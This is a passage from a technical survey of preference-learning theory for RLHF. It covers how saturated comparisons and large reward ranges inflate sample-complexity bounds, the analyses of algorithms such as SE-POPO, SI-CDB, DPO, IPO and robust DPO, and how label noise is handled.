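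*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that a smaller factor is possible under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the total reward is a sum of H per-step rewards between 0 and 1, and that the policy behind the data chooses each action from the current situation alone. In the heater example, such a policy can't coordinate the two hours, so if it produces on–off and off–on runs, it also produces on–on and off–off runs. In the 24-hour case, the paper converts errors on the data to errors under the target policy using a factor of HC = 48, where C is per-step coverage, instead of 17 million.

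Their algorithm learns per-step rewards from trajectory preferences and combines them with a pessimistic estimate of future rewards. Without approximation errors and with enough iterations, its regret is at most of order

√(1 + 1/α) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)],

apart from logarithmic factors. The abstract summarizes this as the rate H²√(C/n) "up to preference-model constants", and the theorem treats the preference model as fixed. The constants α and c, defined in the appendix, depend on the link scale a and on H. In the notation used here,

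α = a²/(2κ), with κ = 2 + e^(aH) + e^(−aH).

The other constant, c, grows only about linearly with aH. The exponential growth comes from α, which is under a square root, so the regret bound grows like e^(aH/2)/a. The table shows the multiplier √(1 + 1/α) for H = 24.

| Link scale a | L = aH | κ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 1 | 5.1 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 13 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 405 | 114 |
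| 0.5 | 12 | 163,000 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 24 | 26 billion | 230,000 |

The most one-sided comparisons are saturated when the link scale a is large, and the labels are mostly noise when it is small because people barely respond to differences in reward. The multiplier is smallest at aH ≈ 2.4, where it is about 2.1H. If a doesn't change with H, the bound grows exponentially with the trajectory length H. Even if a shrinks with H in the most favourable way, the leading term grows like H³ instead of H².

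Part of this is avoidable. The algorithm gives the same weight to its preference loss and its Bellman error, which measures whether the estimated values at successive steps are consistent. The value the proof chooses for this weight makes 1/α multiply both terms in the brackets. With separate weights, the same argument would multiply only √(cHC/n) by 1/α, so the exponential dependence would remain in that term but not in H²√(C/n).

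Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order H²/√n with per-step coverage of at most 2. It applies when each trajectory has a noisy numerical score, not when people compare two trajectories. The construction has only two actions, and their effects on the situation are known, so the difficulty comes from having one score for H separate rewards. Because this problem has no logistic link, the bound does not show whether a factor of e^(aH/2) is necessary when learning from preferences.

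Comparing single actions can avoid the large range. Zhan and colleagues analyse labels that depend on how much each action would earn if the best policy took over afterwards. If one hour's heating decision changes the total by at most 2, while whole days can differ by 24, κ would be 9.5 instead of 26 billion. But annotators would have to judge each action's long-term effect correctly, and the analysis assumes that near-ties between the best action and others are uncommon.

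### Exponential and square-root rates

The bounds above decrease as 1/√n. Chen and Tan prove that regret can decrease exponentially with n when rewards are linear and the set of prompts and responses is finite.

Their algorithm estimates the reward difference between two responses by combining the observed log-odds of other pairs. Suppose 10% of labels compare X with Z directly, 45% compare X with Y, and 45% compare Y with Z. The difference between X and Z can come from the direct comparison or from adding the two steps through Y. If the direct estimate has weight w and the chain has weight 1 − w, the algorithm minimizes

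w²/0.1 + 2(1 − w)²/0.45.

The minimum is about 3.08, at w = 0.31. Chen and Tan call these weights locally optimal because the algorithm computes a separate set for each pair it estimates. The algorithm clips the observed win rates before taking their log-odds, then picks the response that looks at least as good as every other, with no penalty for uncertainty.

The weights are optimal only if labels on all pairs are equally informative. If X and Z differ by 6 and Y is halfway between them, the direct comparison of X and Z is much less informative than the formula implies, and in large samples the weights above give about 4.5 times the lowest achievable variance.

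The minimum in the formula, γ, measures how well the data cover a comparison. If g is the reward gap between the best response and another, the hardness of that comparison is γ/g². The hardness h of the whole problem is the largest such value over all prompts and suboptimal responses. (The paper writes H.) For sufficiently large n, the expected regret is at most

exp(−n/(c_up h)),

where c_up doesn't depend on n or h.

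The rate is exponential because a reward estimate can be wrong without changing the choice. With one pair of responses and n labels, the learner chooses wrongly only if the worse response wins most of the comparisons. For a small reward gap g between the responses, the probability of this falls roughly as exp(−ng²/8). The expected regret is this probability times g.

| Labels | Gap 0.02 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Worst gap for this n |
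|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.006 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00000003 | practically 0 | 0.003 |

For any fixed gap, the regret eventually falls exponentially as the sample size n grows. The last column instead uses the gap that causes the most regret at each n, which is about 1.5/√n and gives a worst-case regret of about 0.34/√n. A much larger gap is easy to detect, and missing a much smaller one adds little regret.

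Both rates are correct because the exponential bound applies to a single problem as its dataset grows, while the square-root bound covers every problem at a given n, including those whose gaps are too small to detect with n labels. Chen and Tan also prove a square-root bound, valid for every n, for their own algorithm. It is slightly better than the √(ln n/n) bound they derive for the expected regret of pessimistic MLE.

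The exponential result also doesn't contradict Theorem 3.9, although the algorithm doesn't use pessimism. Chen and Tan fix each pair's share of the labels, so the number of labels on every compared pair grows with n. In the four-response example, the comparison of B with C always has one label, so its share is 1/n. The difference between A and D depends on that label, which makes γ about n. Since the gap is 1, h is also about n, and n/h stays near 1 as n grows.

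Chen and Tan prove a matching lower bound for problems in which one comparison is much harder than the rest. Each such problem has a counterpart with the same prompts, features and compared pairs, and at most eight times the hardness. For large n, any algorithm's expected regrets on the two problems sum to at least exp(−n/(c_lo h)), so the dependence on h in the exponent is necessary.

But the bounds match only up to constants in the exponent, which depend on L. To limit how easily labels can distinguish two problems, the lower-bound proof bounds the KL divergence between their label distributions by 2ne^L times the average squared difference between their reward differences. Using the maximum curvature gives a factor of n/8 instead. At L = 6, the proof overstates the information in the labels by a factor of about 6,500. The lower bound therefore becomes weaker as L grows, and it can't show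 that large reward differences make learning harder.

A large reward difference Δ between two directly compared responses makes it easier to choose the better one. At Δ = 6, the weaker response wins a majority of five comparisons only about once in 6.6 million sets of five. Five labels are therefore enough to choose correctly, but far too few to estimate Δ.

Saturation harms the policy when the choice depends on a small gap between responses that people compared only with a much worse one. Suppose X's reward is 6.0 higher than W's and Y's is 5.9 higher, and the labels are split equally between comparisons of X with W and of Y with W. Estimating the gap of 0.1 between X and Y with a standard error of 0.05 then takes about 618,000 labels. It would take about 1,600 if people compared X with Y directly. The indirect design needs 385 times as many labels, but its hardness h is only four times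 as large. The remaining factor of about 96 comes from the constant that depends on L.

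## Whether the exponential cost of large reward differences can be avoided

Suppose response A has a reward of 6, B has 5.5 and C has 0, and we want to estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.25. Comparing A with B directly takes about 70 labels. Comparing each of them with C instead takes about 10,400 labels for A and another 10,400 for B. This is the same saturation problem as in the example of X, Y and W.

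The saving doesn't require a perfectly matched opponent:

| Comparisons | Total labels |
|---|---|
| A with B directly | 68 |
| A and B each with a response of reward 4 | 520 |
| A and B each with a response of reward 2 | 2,940 |
| A and B each with C (reward 0) | 20,900 |

L is 6 in every row because C remains a possible response. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on which pairs people compare, and a bound that replaces every pair's curvature with the minimum for L does not reflect this.

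### Curvature near the true difference

Lemma 3.1 uses the floor because the estimate could lie anywhere between −L and L. A property of the logistic function called self-concordance gives a better bound when the estimate is close to the truth. Differentiating σ′ = σ(1 − σ) gives

σ″(Δ) = σ′(Δ)(1 − 2σ(Δ)).

The last factor lies between −1 and 1, so |σ″| ≤ σ′. The logarithm of the curvature therefore changes by at most 1 when Δ changes by 1, which means that for any error h

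e^(−|h|) σ′(Δ) ≤ σ′(Δ + h) ≤ e^(|h|) σ′(Δ).

If the estimate differs from the true difference Δ by h, the curvature between them is at least e^(−|h|) times its value at Δ, or about 61% of that value when |h| = 0.5. For an evenly matched pair with L = 6, the floor is only 1% of the curvature at Δ. Integrating the e^(−|h|) bound twice shows that the error raises the expected log loss by at least σ′(Δ)(|h| − 1 + e^(−|h|)), which is close to ½σ′(Δ)h² when h is small.

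With many weights, we can measure the error using the Fisher information matrix H, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, instead of the data covariance Σ. Each pair's noise covariance equals its curvature, so if g is the gradient at the true weights, the expected value of gᵀH⁻¹g is exactly d/n, with no factor of κ.

The argument works only once the estimate is close to the truth. Jun, Jain and colleagues proved a bound in 2021 that makes this condition explicit, and Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, restate it. Let m be the number of distinct feature differences in the dataset. If xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ/n is at most 1/γ for every labelled pair, where

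γ = 64(d ln 6 + ln((2 + m)/δ)),

then the error in the reward difference for a feature difference x is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2.4 √(xᵀH⁻¹x · ln(2(2 + m)/δ)/n).

For one pair with Δ = 6, the condition holds after about 153,000 labels, and the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence after about 280,000. The bound of Guoxi Chen and colleagues requires about 50 million labels for the same guarantee, and the normal approximation gives an estimate of 39,000. The number of labels now grows in proportion to κ instead of κ², and for an unsaturated pair it depends on that pair's own curvature.

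### The worst-case factor in logistic bandits

Researchers first developed this kind of analysis for logistic bandits. In each round, a learner chooses an action with some reward r and sees a yes with probability σ(r) or a no otherwise. This is equivalent to comparing the action with a fixed response of reward zero. The learner's regret is the difference between the best action's probability of a yes and the chosen action's, summed over T rounds.

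According to Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, early regret bounds contained a potentially large factor of κ, and Faury and colleagues moved it to a lower-order term in 2020. Their bound, which Zhang and colleagues quote, is of order

d√T + κd²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The factor κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with √T. But with d = 10 and L = 6, the κd² term remains the larger one for about the first 16 million rounds.

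Abeille and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2021 of order d√(T/κ*), where κ* is the inverse curvature at the best action. The bound seems to imply that saturation helps, because regret here is measured in probabilities. If every good action already gets a yes 99.8% of the time, choosing the wrong one adds almost no regret.

Shuai Liu and colleagues prove that, for large enough T, no learner judged only on its final choice can guarantee a shortfall in probability below order d/√(κ*T). In their construction, every action has a reward close to some large value. Dividing by the slope of the link, 1/κ*, gives a shortfall in reward of order d√(κ*/T), so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy in reward grows in proportion to κ*. This growth comes from comparing A and B only with C, and no choice among those actions avoids it. If the learner could compare two of the actions with each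 other, the reward differences would be close to zero, where the curvature is about 1/4.

Some of their experiments also added actions that had low rewards but gave informative answers. With these actions available, methods that explored freely needed far fewer rounds to find a good final action. Methods designed to keep regret low during learning avoided these actions and didn't benefit.

### Replacing the opponent

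Some online RLHF methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly all of these comparisons, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm called SE-POPO. The algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent policy, uses the trained policy as the next opponent, and repeats this about L times.

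Within each interval, the learner tries to beat the opponent almost as often as the best policy would. It maximizes the likelihood of the labels plus a bonus for a high predicted win probability, which encourages it to try responses that might do well. Earlier methods gave the bonus for a high predicted reward.

A simplified example shows why repetition helps. Suppose the best response has a reward of 6, the first opponent has a reward of 0, and the learner finds a response in each interval whose win probability is 0.1 below the best response's.

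| Interval | Opponent's reward | Best response's win probability | Learned response's win probability | Learned response's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.979 | 0.879 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.864 | 0.764 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.663 | 0.563 | 5.6 |

To reach 5.6 in one interval against the first opponent, the learner would have to come within 0.0013 of the best win probability instead of 0.1.

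A lemma makes the last step precise. If a response is at most 1 better than the opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20L times its shortfall in win probability. Without that condition, the factor could be of order e^L. The resulting number of labels for a policy within ε of the best is of order

dL⁷/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class. This is polynomial in L, but the power is high. Ignoring constants, L⁷ is smaller than e^L only when L exceeds about 21.5, which corresponds to odds of two billion to one. Compared with a bound that grows like e^(2L), the crossover is at about L = 6.6.

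The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features. If rewards are linear in those features, win probabilities generally aren't, because they follow the logistic curve. Mingyu Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a related measure, the global eluder dimension, can reflect the worst-case curvature, so replacing d could bring back an exponential factor.

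The experiments provide weaker evidence. Mingyu Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for a method with a reward-based bonus and 72.4% for one with no bonus. In a separate test without a bonus, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% after the third round, compared with 89.4% when one came from the initial policy. These differences are in the predicted direction, but the experiments didn't vary the range of rewards, and the version of SE-POPO tested dropped part of the bonus to save computation.

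Measuring regret in win probabilities is not enough to remove the exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this regret and updates the opponent, but it adds a bonus for pairs whose features earlier comparisons cover poorly. The theoretical size of this bonus is inversely proportional to the curvature floor, so it grows like e^L. The practical version of the method replaces this size with a value scaled to past comparisons.

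### Comparing two near-optimal responses

SI-CDB, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, chooses both responses itself. For each prompt, it first fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood and takes the response a with the highest estimated reward. It then considers every reward function r whose log loss is close to the minimum, and picks the opponent b that, together with some such r, maximizes

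2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a).

Apart from a constant, this equals the estimated reward of b plus twice the amount by which b's reward relative to a's is higher under r than under r̂. Suppose the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 6, 5.5 and 0. Plausible reward functions could raise B by up to 0.5 relative to A, and C by up to 1.5. B then scores 5.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.5 and C scores 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the algorithm compares A with B, although C's reward is more uncertain. If the uncertainty about B falls below 0.25, A has the highest score and the algorithm pairs it with itself.

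The regret in each round is the sum of the shortfalls of a and b relative to the best response. The difference in reward between a and b can't exceed this sum. For example, if a falls short by 0.2 and b by 0.5, they differ by 0.3. Low regret therefore guarantees an informative comparison. The argument depends on counting both shortfalls, because if regret counted only a's, a learner could have no regret while comparing the best response with C forever, and would learn almost nothing from the labels.

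The proof divides the rounds into two groups.

1. The selection rule ensures that a round's regret is at most the error of r̂ plus twice the error of the chosen r, where both errors concern the reward difference between a and b. If both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u. The true difference is then at most 3u and the estimated ones at most 4u, so the relevant curvature is at least σ′(4u), whatever the value of L.
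2. If either error exceeds u, the comparison may be saturated. But an error of that size raises the expected log loss by at least u²/(2κ), and the reward functions under consideration must all fit the past comparisons well. Such rounds can therefore happen only a limited number of times.

For linear rewards between −B and B, so that L = 2B, the total regret after T comparisons is of order

d√(BT) + d²B²κ²,

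apart from logarithmic factors. The second term grows like e^(2L) but only logarithmically with T. Di and colleagues had already removed κ from the main term for linear rewards in 2025, by weighting each comparison by its estimated curvature. Zhang and colleagues extend this to general reward functions and improve the main term's dependence on B from B^(3/2) to B^(1/2).

The exponential term is still large. With d = 10 and L = 6, it is about 148 million if we ignore constants and logarithms. Regret in a single round cannot exceed 12, so the bound is trivial until about 12 million comparisons, and the main term exceeds the exponential term only after about 70 trillion. Part of the exponential term's size comes from the proof. The available complexity bound covers only very small excess losses, so the proof sets u to 1/√κ, which adds a second factor of κ. A bound that covered larger losses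 would allow a constant u and a term proportional to κ. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm searches all responses and plausible reward functions exactly in each round, which would take a very large amount of computation for a language model.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer may already have the responses and only need to decide which pairs to send to annotators. Zhao and Jun study this problem for a pool of prompts with two responses each, where the aim is to identify the better response in every pair. Standard designs ask for labels where the estimated reward difference is most uncertain. But if the estimate is 3 ± 2, the better response is already clear, whereas an estimate of 0.3 ± 0.8 leaves it open. Their greedy rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

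width of the uncertainty − |estimated difference|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In a test case with d unrelated pairs, d − 1 of them have a difference of 1 and one has a small difference ε. The greedy rule needs a number of labels of order d + 1/ε², while a rule that looks only at uncertainty needs d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 200 and 10,000 before constants and logarithms.

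Another algorithm has a more general guarantee. It begins with a warm-up phase that brings the estimate close to the truth, and the length of this phase is proportional to κ. With 10 features, 1,000 pairs and L = 6, the formula gives a warm-up of more than 300 million labels. The leading term of the guarantee is also optimal only up to a factor of κ/8, or about 51 at L = 6. Local curvature improves the main phase, as in the bandit results, but the warm-up length still depends on the worst-case curvature. The greedy rule has no warm-up, but its guarantee covers only the test case.

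However, the pair with the closest rewards isn't always the most informative. The information a label gives about the weights is the curvature multiplied by xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the two responses' features, so two nearly identical responses are evenly matched but give very little information. Suppose a feature has a weight of 6 and we can choose how much two responses differ in it. A label gives the most information about the weight when the reward difference is about 2.4, almost five times as much as at a difference of 6. Two responses with very different features but similar total rewards are even better for learning how those features trade off.

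### Lower bounds that are exponential in different quantities

Some online algorithms need exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan (2025) prove two such results in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. The results are easy to confuse because both contain r_max, the largest permitted reward.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy and adds a bonus for optimistic rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0. If the good response doesn't appear early, the bonus keeps favouring the two bad ones, because their gaps to the good response are uncertain and comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The probability of drawing the good response falls to at most e^(−r_max/τ), since a policy with a KL penalty weights each response by e^(r/τ). With probability at least 0.16, the policy's objective stays at least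 0.5 below the optimum for about ½e^(r_max/τ) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if r_max = 1 and τ = 0.1.

This failure occurs without saturation. The true rewards differ by at most 1, so the curvature is at least 0.197, and a single draw of the good response would produce useful labels. The exponent r_max/τ describes how strongly the policy concentrates on the responses it currently favours, whereas L describes how predictable people's choices are.

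The other result does involve saturation. The rewards are now 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and the learner compares each response from its current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. The reference produces each of the two good responses with probability 1/N and otherwise produces the bad one. With probability at least 1/64, the learned policy remains at least 0.01 below the optimum for the smaller of N and ½e^(r_max) rounds. Here r_max equals L, so the bound is exponential in the range of rewards, but only if good responses are also exponentially rare under the reference. With L = 6, the bound covers at most 202 rounds. If N is 50, it covers only 50 rounds, because the reference soon produces a good response for comparison.

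Both results apply to particular ways of choosing pairs, so they don't rule out better ones. Li and Yan give an algorithm that compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measures optimism relative to the current policy. With A possible responses and no KL penalty, its regret is of order

(A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max)√T,

apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike the bound for SI-CDB, this has no exponential term even at small T. It covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, though, and a language model's list of possible responses is far too long for a factor of A². Still, it shows that large reward differences alone don't force a learner to pay an exponential price. To choose the best response, the learner never needs an accurate estimate of how much worse the bad ones are.

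### Results that fix the range of rewards

Other papers have no factor of e^L because they fix L at 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With a link scale of 1, this assumption keeps κ at or below 5.1, so the effect of saturation is a small constant.

Their algorithm trains on the best-fitting reward without adding optimism or pessimism. This works because a policy with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy produces. For rewards between 0 and 1, its probability for a response is between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times the reference's. The online regret grows only logarithmically with T, but it contains a factor of e^(1/τ). For a fixed dataset, the sufficient number of labels is

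(6/τ) e^(2/τ + 1) C ln(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover pairs drawn from the reference policy. The error ε appears to the first power instead of the usual second. With perfect coverage (C = 1), N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 12,000 labels at τ = 1 and about 8 trillion at τ = 0.1. If rewards instead ranged from 0 to 6 with the same τ, e^(2/τ) would become e^(12/τ), and the constant that comes from the link would grow as well.

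An online learner can avoid the exponential dependence on 1/τ by exploring deliberately. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order d/τ or √(dT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension. Their bound for greedy sampling has ln T in place of d, but a factor of e^(2/τ)/τ remains. In a small simulation with numerical rewards instead of comparisons, greedy sampling had lower regret when the KL penalty was moderate or strong, and the optimistic method did better when it was very weak. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, so these results don't address large reward differences.

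### What carries over to a fixed dataset

The sharper bound of Jun and colleagues still applies in offline preference learning, since it was designed for comparisons chosen in advance, and it affects which policy a pessimistic learner picks. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 comparisons of A with B, whose rewards differ by 0.5, and L is 6 because of responses such as C. By the local bound, the estimated difference is within 0.24 of the truth with 95% confidence, so a learner that uses B as its reference will usually choose A. The bound of Guoxi Chen and colleagues gives 32, which is more than the largest possible error of 12, so a learner that used it would stay with B.

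The same idea suggests computing the penalty in pessimistic MLE from H instead of Σ. Each comparison then counts according to its curvature, so a direction that the dataset covers only with one-sided pairs gets a larger penalty than one it covers with close pairs. H depends on the unknown true weights, but when the bound's condition holds, evaluating H at the estimate changes the width by a factor of at most about 1.5. Checking the condition is harder, since it also depends on the true weights. A learner that relies on the worst case for L needs a number of labels proportional to κ to guarantee that the condition holds.

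The bound also requires that the labels did not influence which pairs were compared, and real datasets may violate this. Zhao and Jun choose their pairs adaptively, so they have annotators label all the chosen pairs again before fitting the final model. A dataset built up over several rounds of RLHF has the same problem, because earlier labels shaped the policies that generated the later responses.

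No analysis or weighting can supply information that the labels lack. If the dataset compares A and B only with C, estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.25 still takes about 10,400 labels for each of the two comparisons, a figure already based on the true curvature. A developer can choose pairs with closer rewards only before collecting the labels. One who buys annotations in batches can do this between deliveries, for example by replacing the opponent with the latest policy, as SE-POPO does.

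## Near-certain preferences, noisy labels and direct preference optimization

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, which makes them trivially unanimous. The results so far assume a limit L on reward differences, which keeps estimates finite. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has no such limit, and its KL penalty doesn't impose one.

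### How DPO replaces the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the third stage of RLHF, which maximizes the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence. For a known reward, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ ln Z(x).

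Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference:

Δ = τh, where h = ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

DPO puts this Δ into the usual log loss and adjusts the policy's weights directly. Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.3 and the Zuma answer with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.005. Then h = ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. With τ = 1, the policy implies that people prefer the Ramaphosa answer 80% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the same policy implies only 53%, so it would have to move much further from the reference to imply 80%.

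Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function corresponds to some policy, apart from a baseline that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

However, the loss depends on the two probabilities only through h. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that both responses can become less likely while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. If the probabilities in the example fell to 0.15 and 0.001, h would rise to 1.61, and the lost probability would go to other answers that nobody had compared.

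### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

For a pair whose labels all agree, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−τh)), which keeps falling as h grows and has no minimum, however large τ is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) work out the effect on the policy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

If the reference policy produces two responses to a prompt equally often and 80% of people prefer the first, DPO's optimum is h = 1.39/τ. The trained policy then produces the first response with probability 0.80 at τ = 1 and 0.53 at τ = 10, so a stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference. If the labels unanimously favor the first response, its optimal probability is 1 at every τ. Unanimity is often due to chance when each pair has only a few labels.

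A separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a minimum. They argue that in practice reward models underfit unanimous preferences, and the finite rewards keep the KL penalty effective. For example, with a reward difference of 6 and τ = 10, the policy above would produce the first response with probability 0.65. They suggest this may make ordinary RLHF more robust than DPO, but they don't test it.

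Stopping early has a similar effect on DPO. The gradient for a unanimous pair shrinks like e^(−Δ), so in a simple model with a constant step size, training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to Δ. Theory that assumes full convergence may therefore exaggerate the problem. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li instead analyse DPO and related methods after a finite number of steps, and describe how generalization worsens as label noise increases.

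### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Their general objective is the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. With this Ψ, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

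Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses p itself, which can't exceed 1. For each labelled pair, it minimizes

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h compares the preferred response with the other one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the same loss with τh and a target of 1/2. The loss rises again if τh exceeds 1/2, so even a unanimous pair has a finite optimum. If a share f of labels favours the first response, and these are the only two responses, the optimum is τh = f − 1/2. The table shows the results for τ = 1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often.

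| Share preferring the first response | DPO: optimal τh | DPO: probability of the first response | IPO: optimal τh | IPO: probability of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

IPO estimates a different quantity from the Bradley–Terry reward, so it isn't a more accurate way to estimate large rewards. In this quantity, preferences of 99% and 99.99% are almost the same, although their log-odds differ by 4.6. Treating them as nearly equal helps if such differences are mostly sampling noise, but it loses information if they are real.

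The original evidence for IPO is small in scale. One experiment compared each pair of three responses once, with consistent results. At every τ tested, DPO converged to a policy that always produced the top response, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. Azar and colleagues also report another experiment in which one response never won and DPO drove its probability to zero. The dataset they print for that experiment contains no comparison with that response, so it is probably a misprint. They left tests on language models to future work.

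According to Wei and colleagues, Calandriello and others showed in 2024 that minimizing the IPO loss on online data, which includes new comparisons, is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. Here, that means finding a policy that does at least as well against itself as any other policy does against it. This result doesn't apply to a fixed dataset.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps an explicit reward model and trains the policy to reproduce its reward differences. Finite rewards give the policy finite targets, but the reward model is still fitted to the same noisy preferences. The paper therefore adds a pessimistic version that maximizes the worst-case improvement across several plausible reward models.

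For DPO, Wills and colleagues prove a guarantee about choices rather than rewards. They define accuracy as how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference policy. This accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.001 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, whatever the value of L, whereas at L = 6 the same excess loss is compatible with a reward error of 0.90.

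### Label smoothing and random answers

Label smoothing keeps the log loss but replaces a certain label with a nearly certain one. With a smoothing rate of q, the loss for a label favouring the first response is

−(1 − q) ln σ(Δ) − q ln σ(−Δ).

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − (1 − q), so the minimum is at

Δ = ln((1 − q)/q).

For q = 0.1, this value is about 2.2. If Δ goes above it, the gradient changes sign and reduces Δ. The same formula converts β into L, with q in place of β. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) credit Eric Mitchell with applying the idea to DPO in 2023, under the name conservative DPO.

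A finite Δ can still change the policy greatly, because h = Δ/τ. With τ = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the optimum for a unanimous pair multiplies the odds between the two responses by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. At the same τ, IPO multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148.

Christiano and colleagues used a different device in their 2017 experiments. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. The preference probability becomes

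p = 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ),

which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. This limits the loss on a contrary label. At Δ = 10, that loss is 3.0 instead of 10, so an occasional wrong click has much less influence. But it doesn't limit Δ, since a unanimous pair's loss still falls as Δ grows, towards −ln 0.95.

The two methods also move estimates in opposite directions. Label smoothing with q = 0.05 pulls the predicted probability towards 1/2, while the random-answer term accounts for some of the disagreement as mistakes, which makes the estimated underlying preference stronger.

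| Share of labels for the first response | Ordinary estimate of Δ | Label smoothing, q = 0.05 | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 2.94 | infinite |

If 5% of labels are flipped at random, the last column is correct for large samples and smoothing increases the bias. Smoothing is therefore better understood as a limit on confidence than as a correction for noise.

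Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan propose a loss that does correct for flips. If ℓ(Δ) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ(−Δ) the loss for the opposite label, their robust DPO uses

[(1 − q)ℓ(Δ) − qℓ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2q).

Averaged over random label flips with probability q, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. For a single pair, it gives the same finite estimates as the random-answer column. For a unanimous pair, however, it is worse than ordinary DPO, because the loss falls towards minus infinity as Δ grows and the gradient does not shrink to zero. With q = 0.1, the gradient's size approaches 0.125. Only a limit on the weights or an early stop prevents Δ from growing.

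Robust DPO outperformed both ordinary DPO and label smoothing in tests with noise added to the preferences, on film-review text and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The theory behind robust DPO assumes a known flip rate, but in practice the flip rate is tuned by cross-validation.

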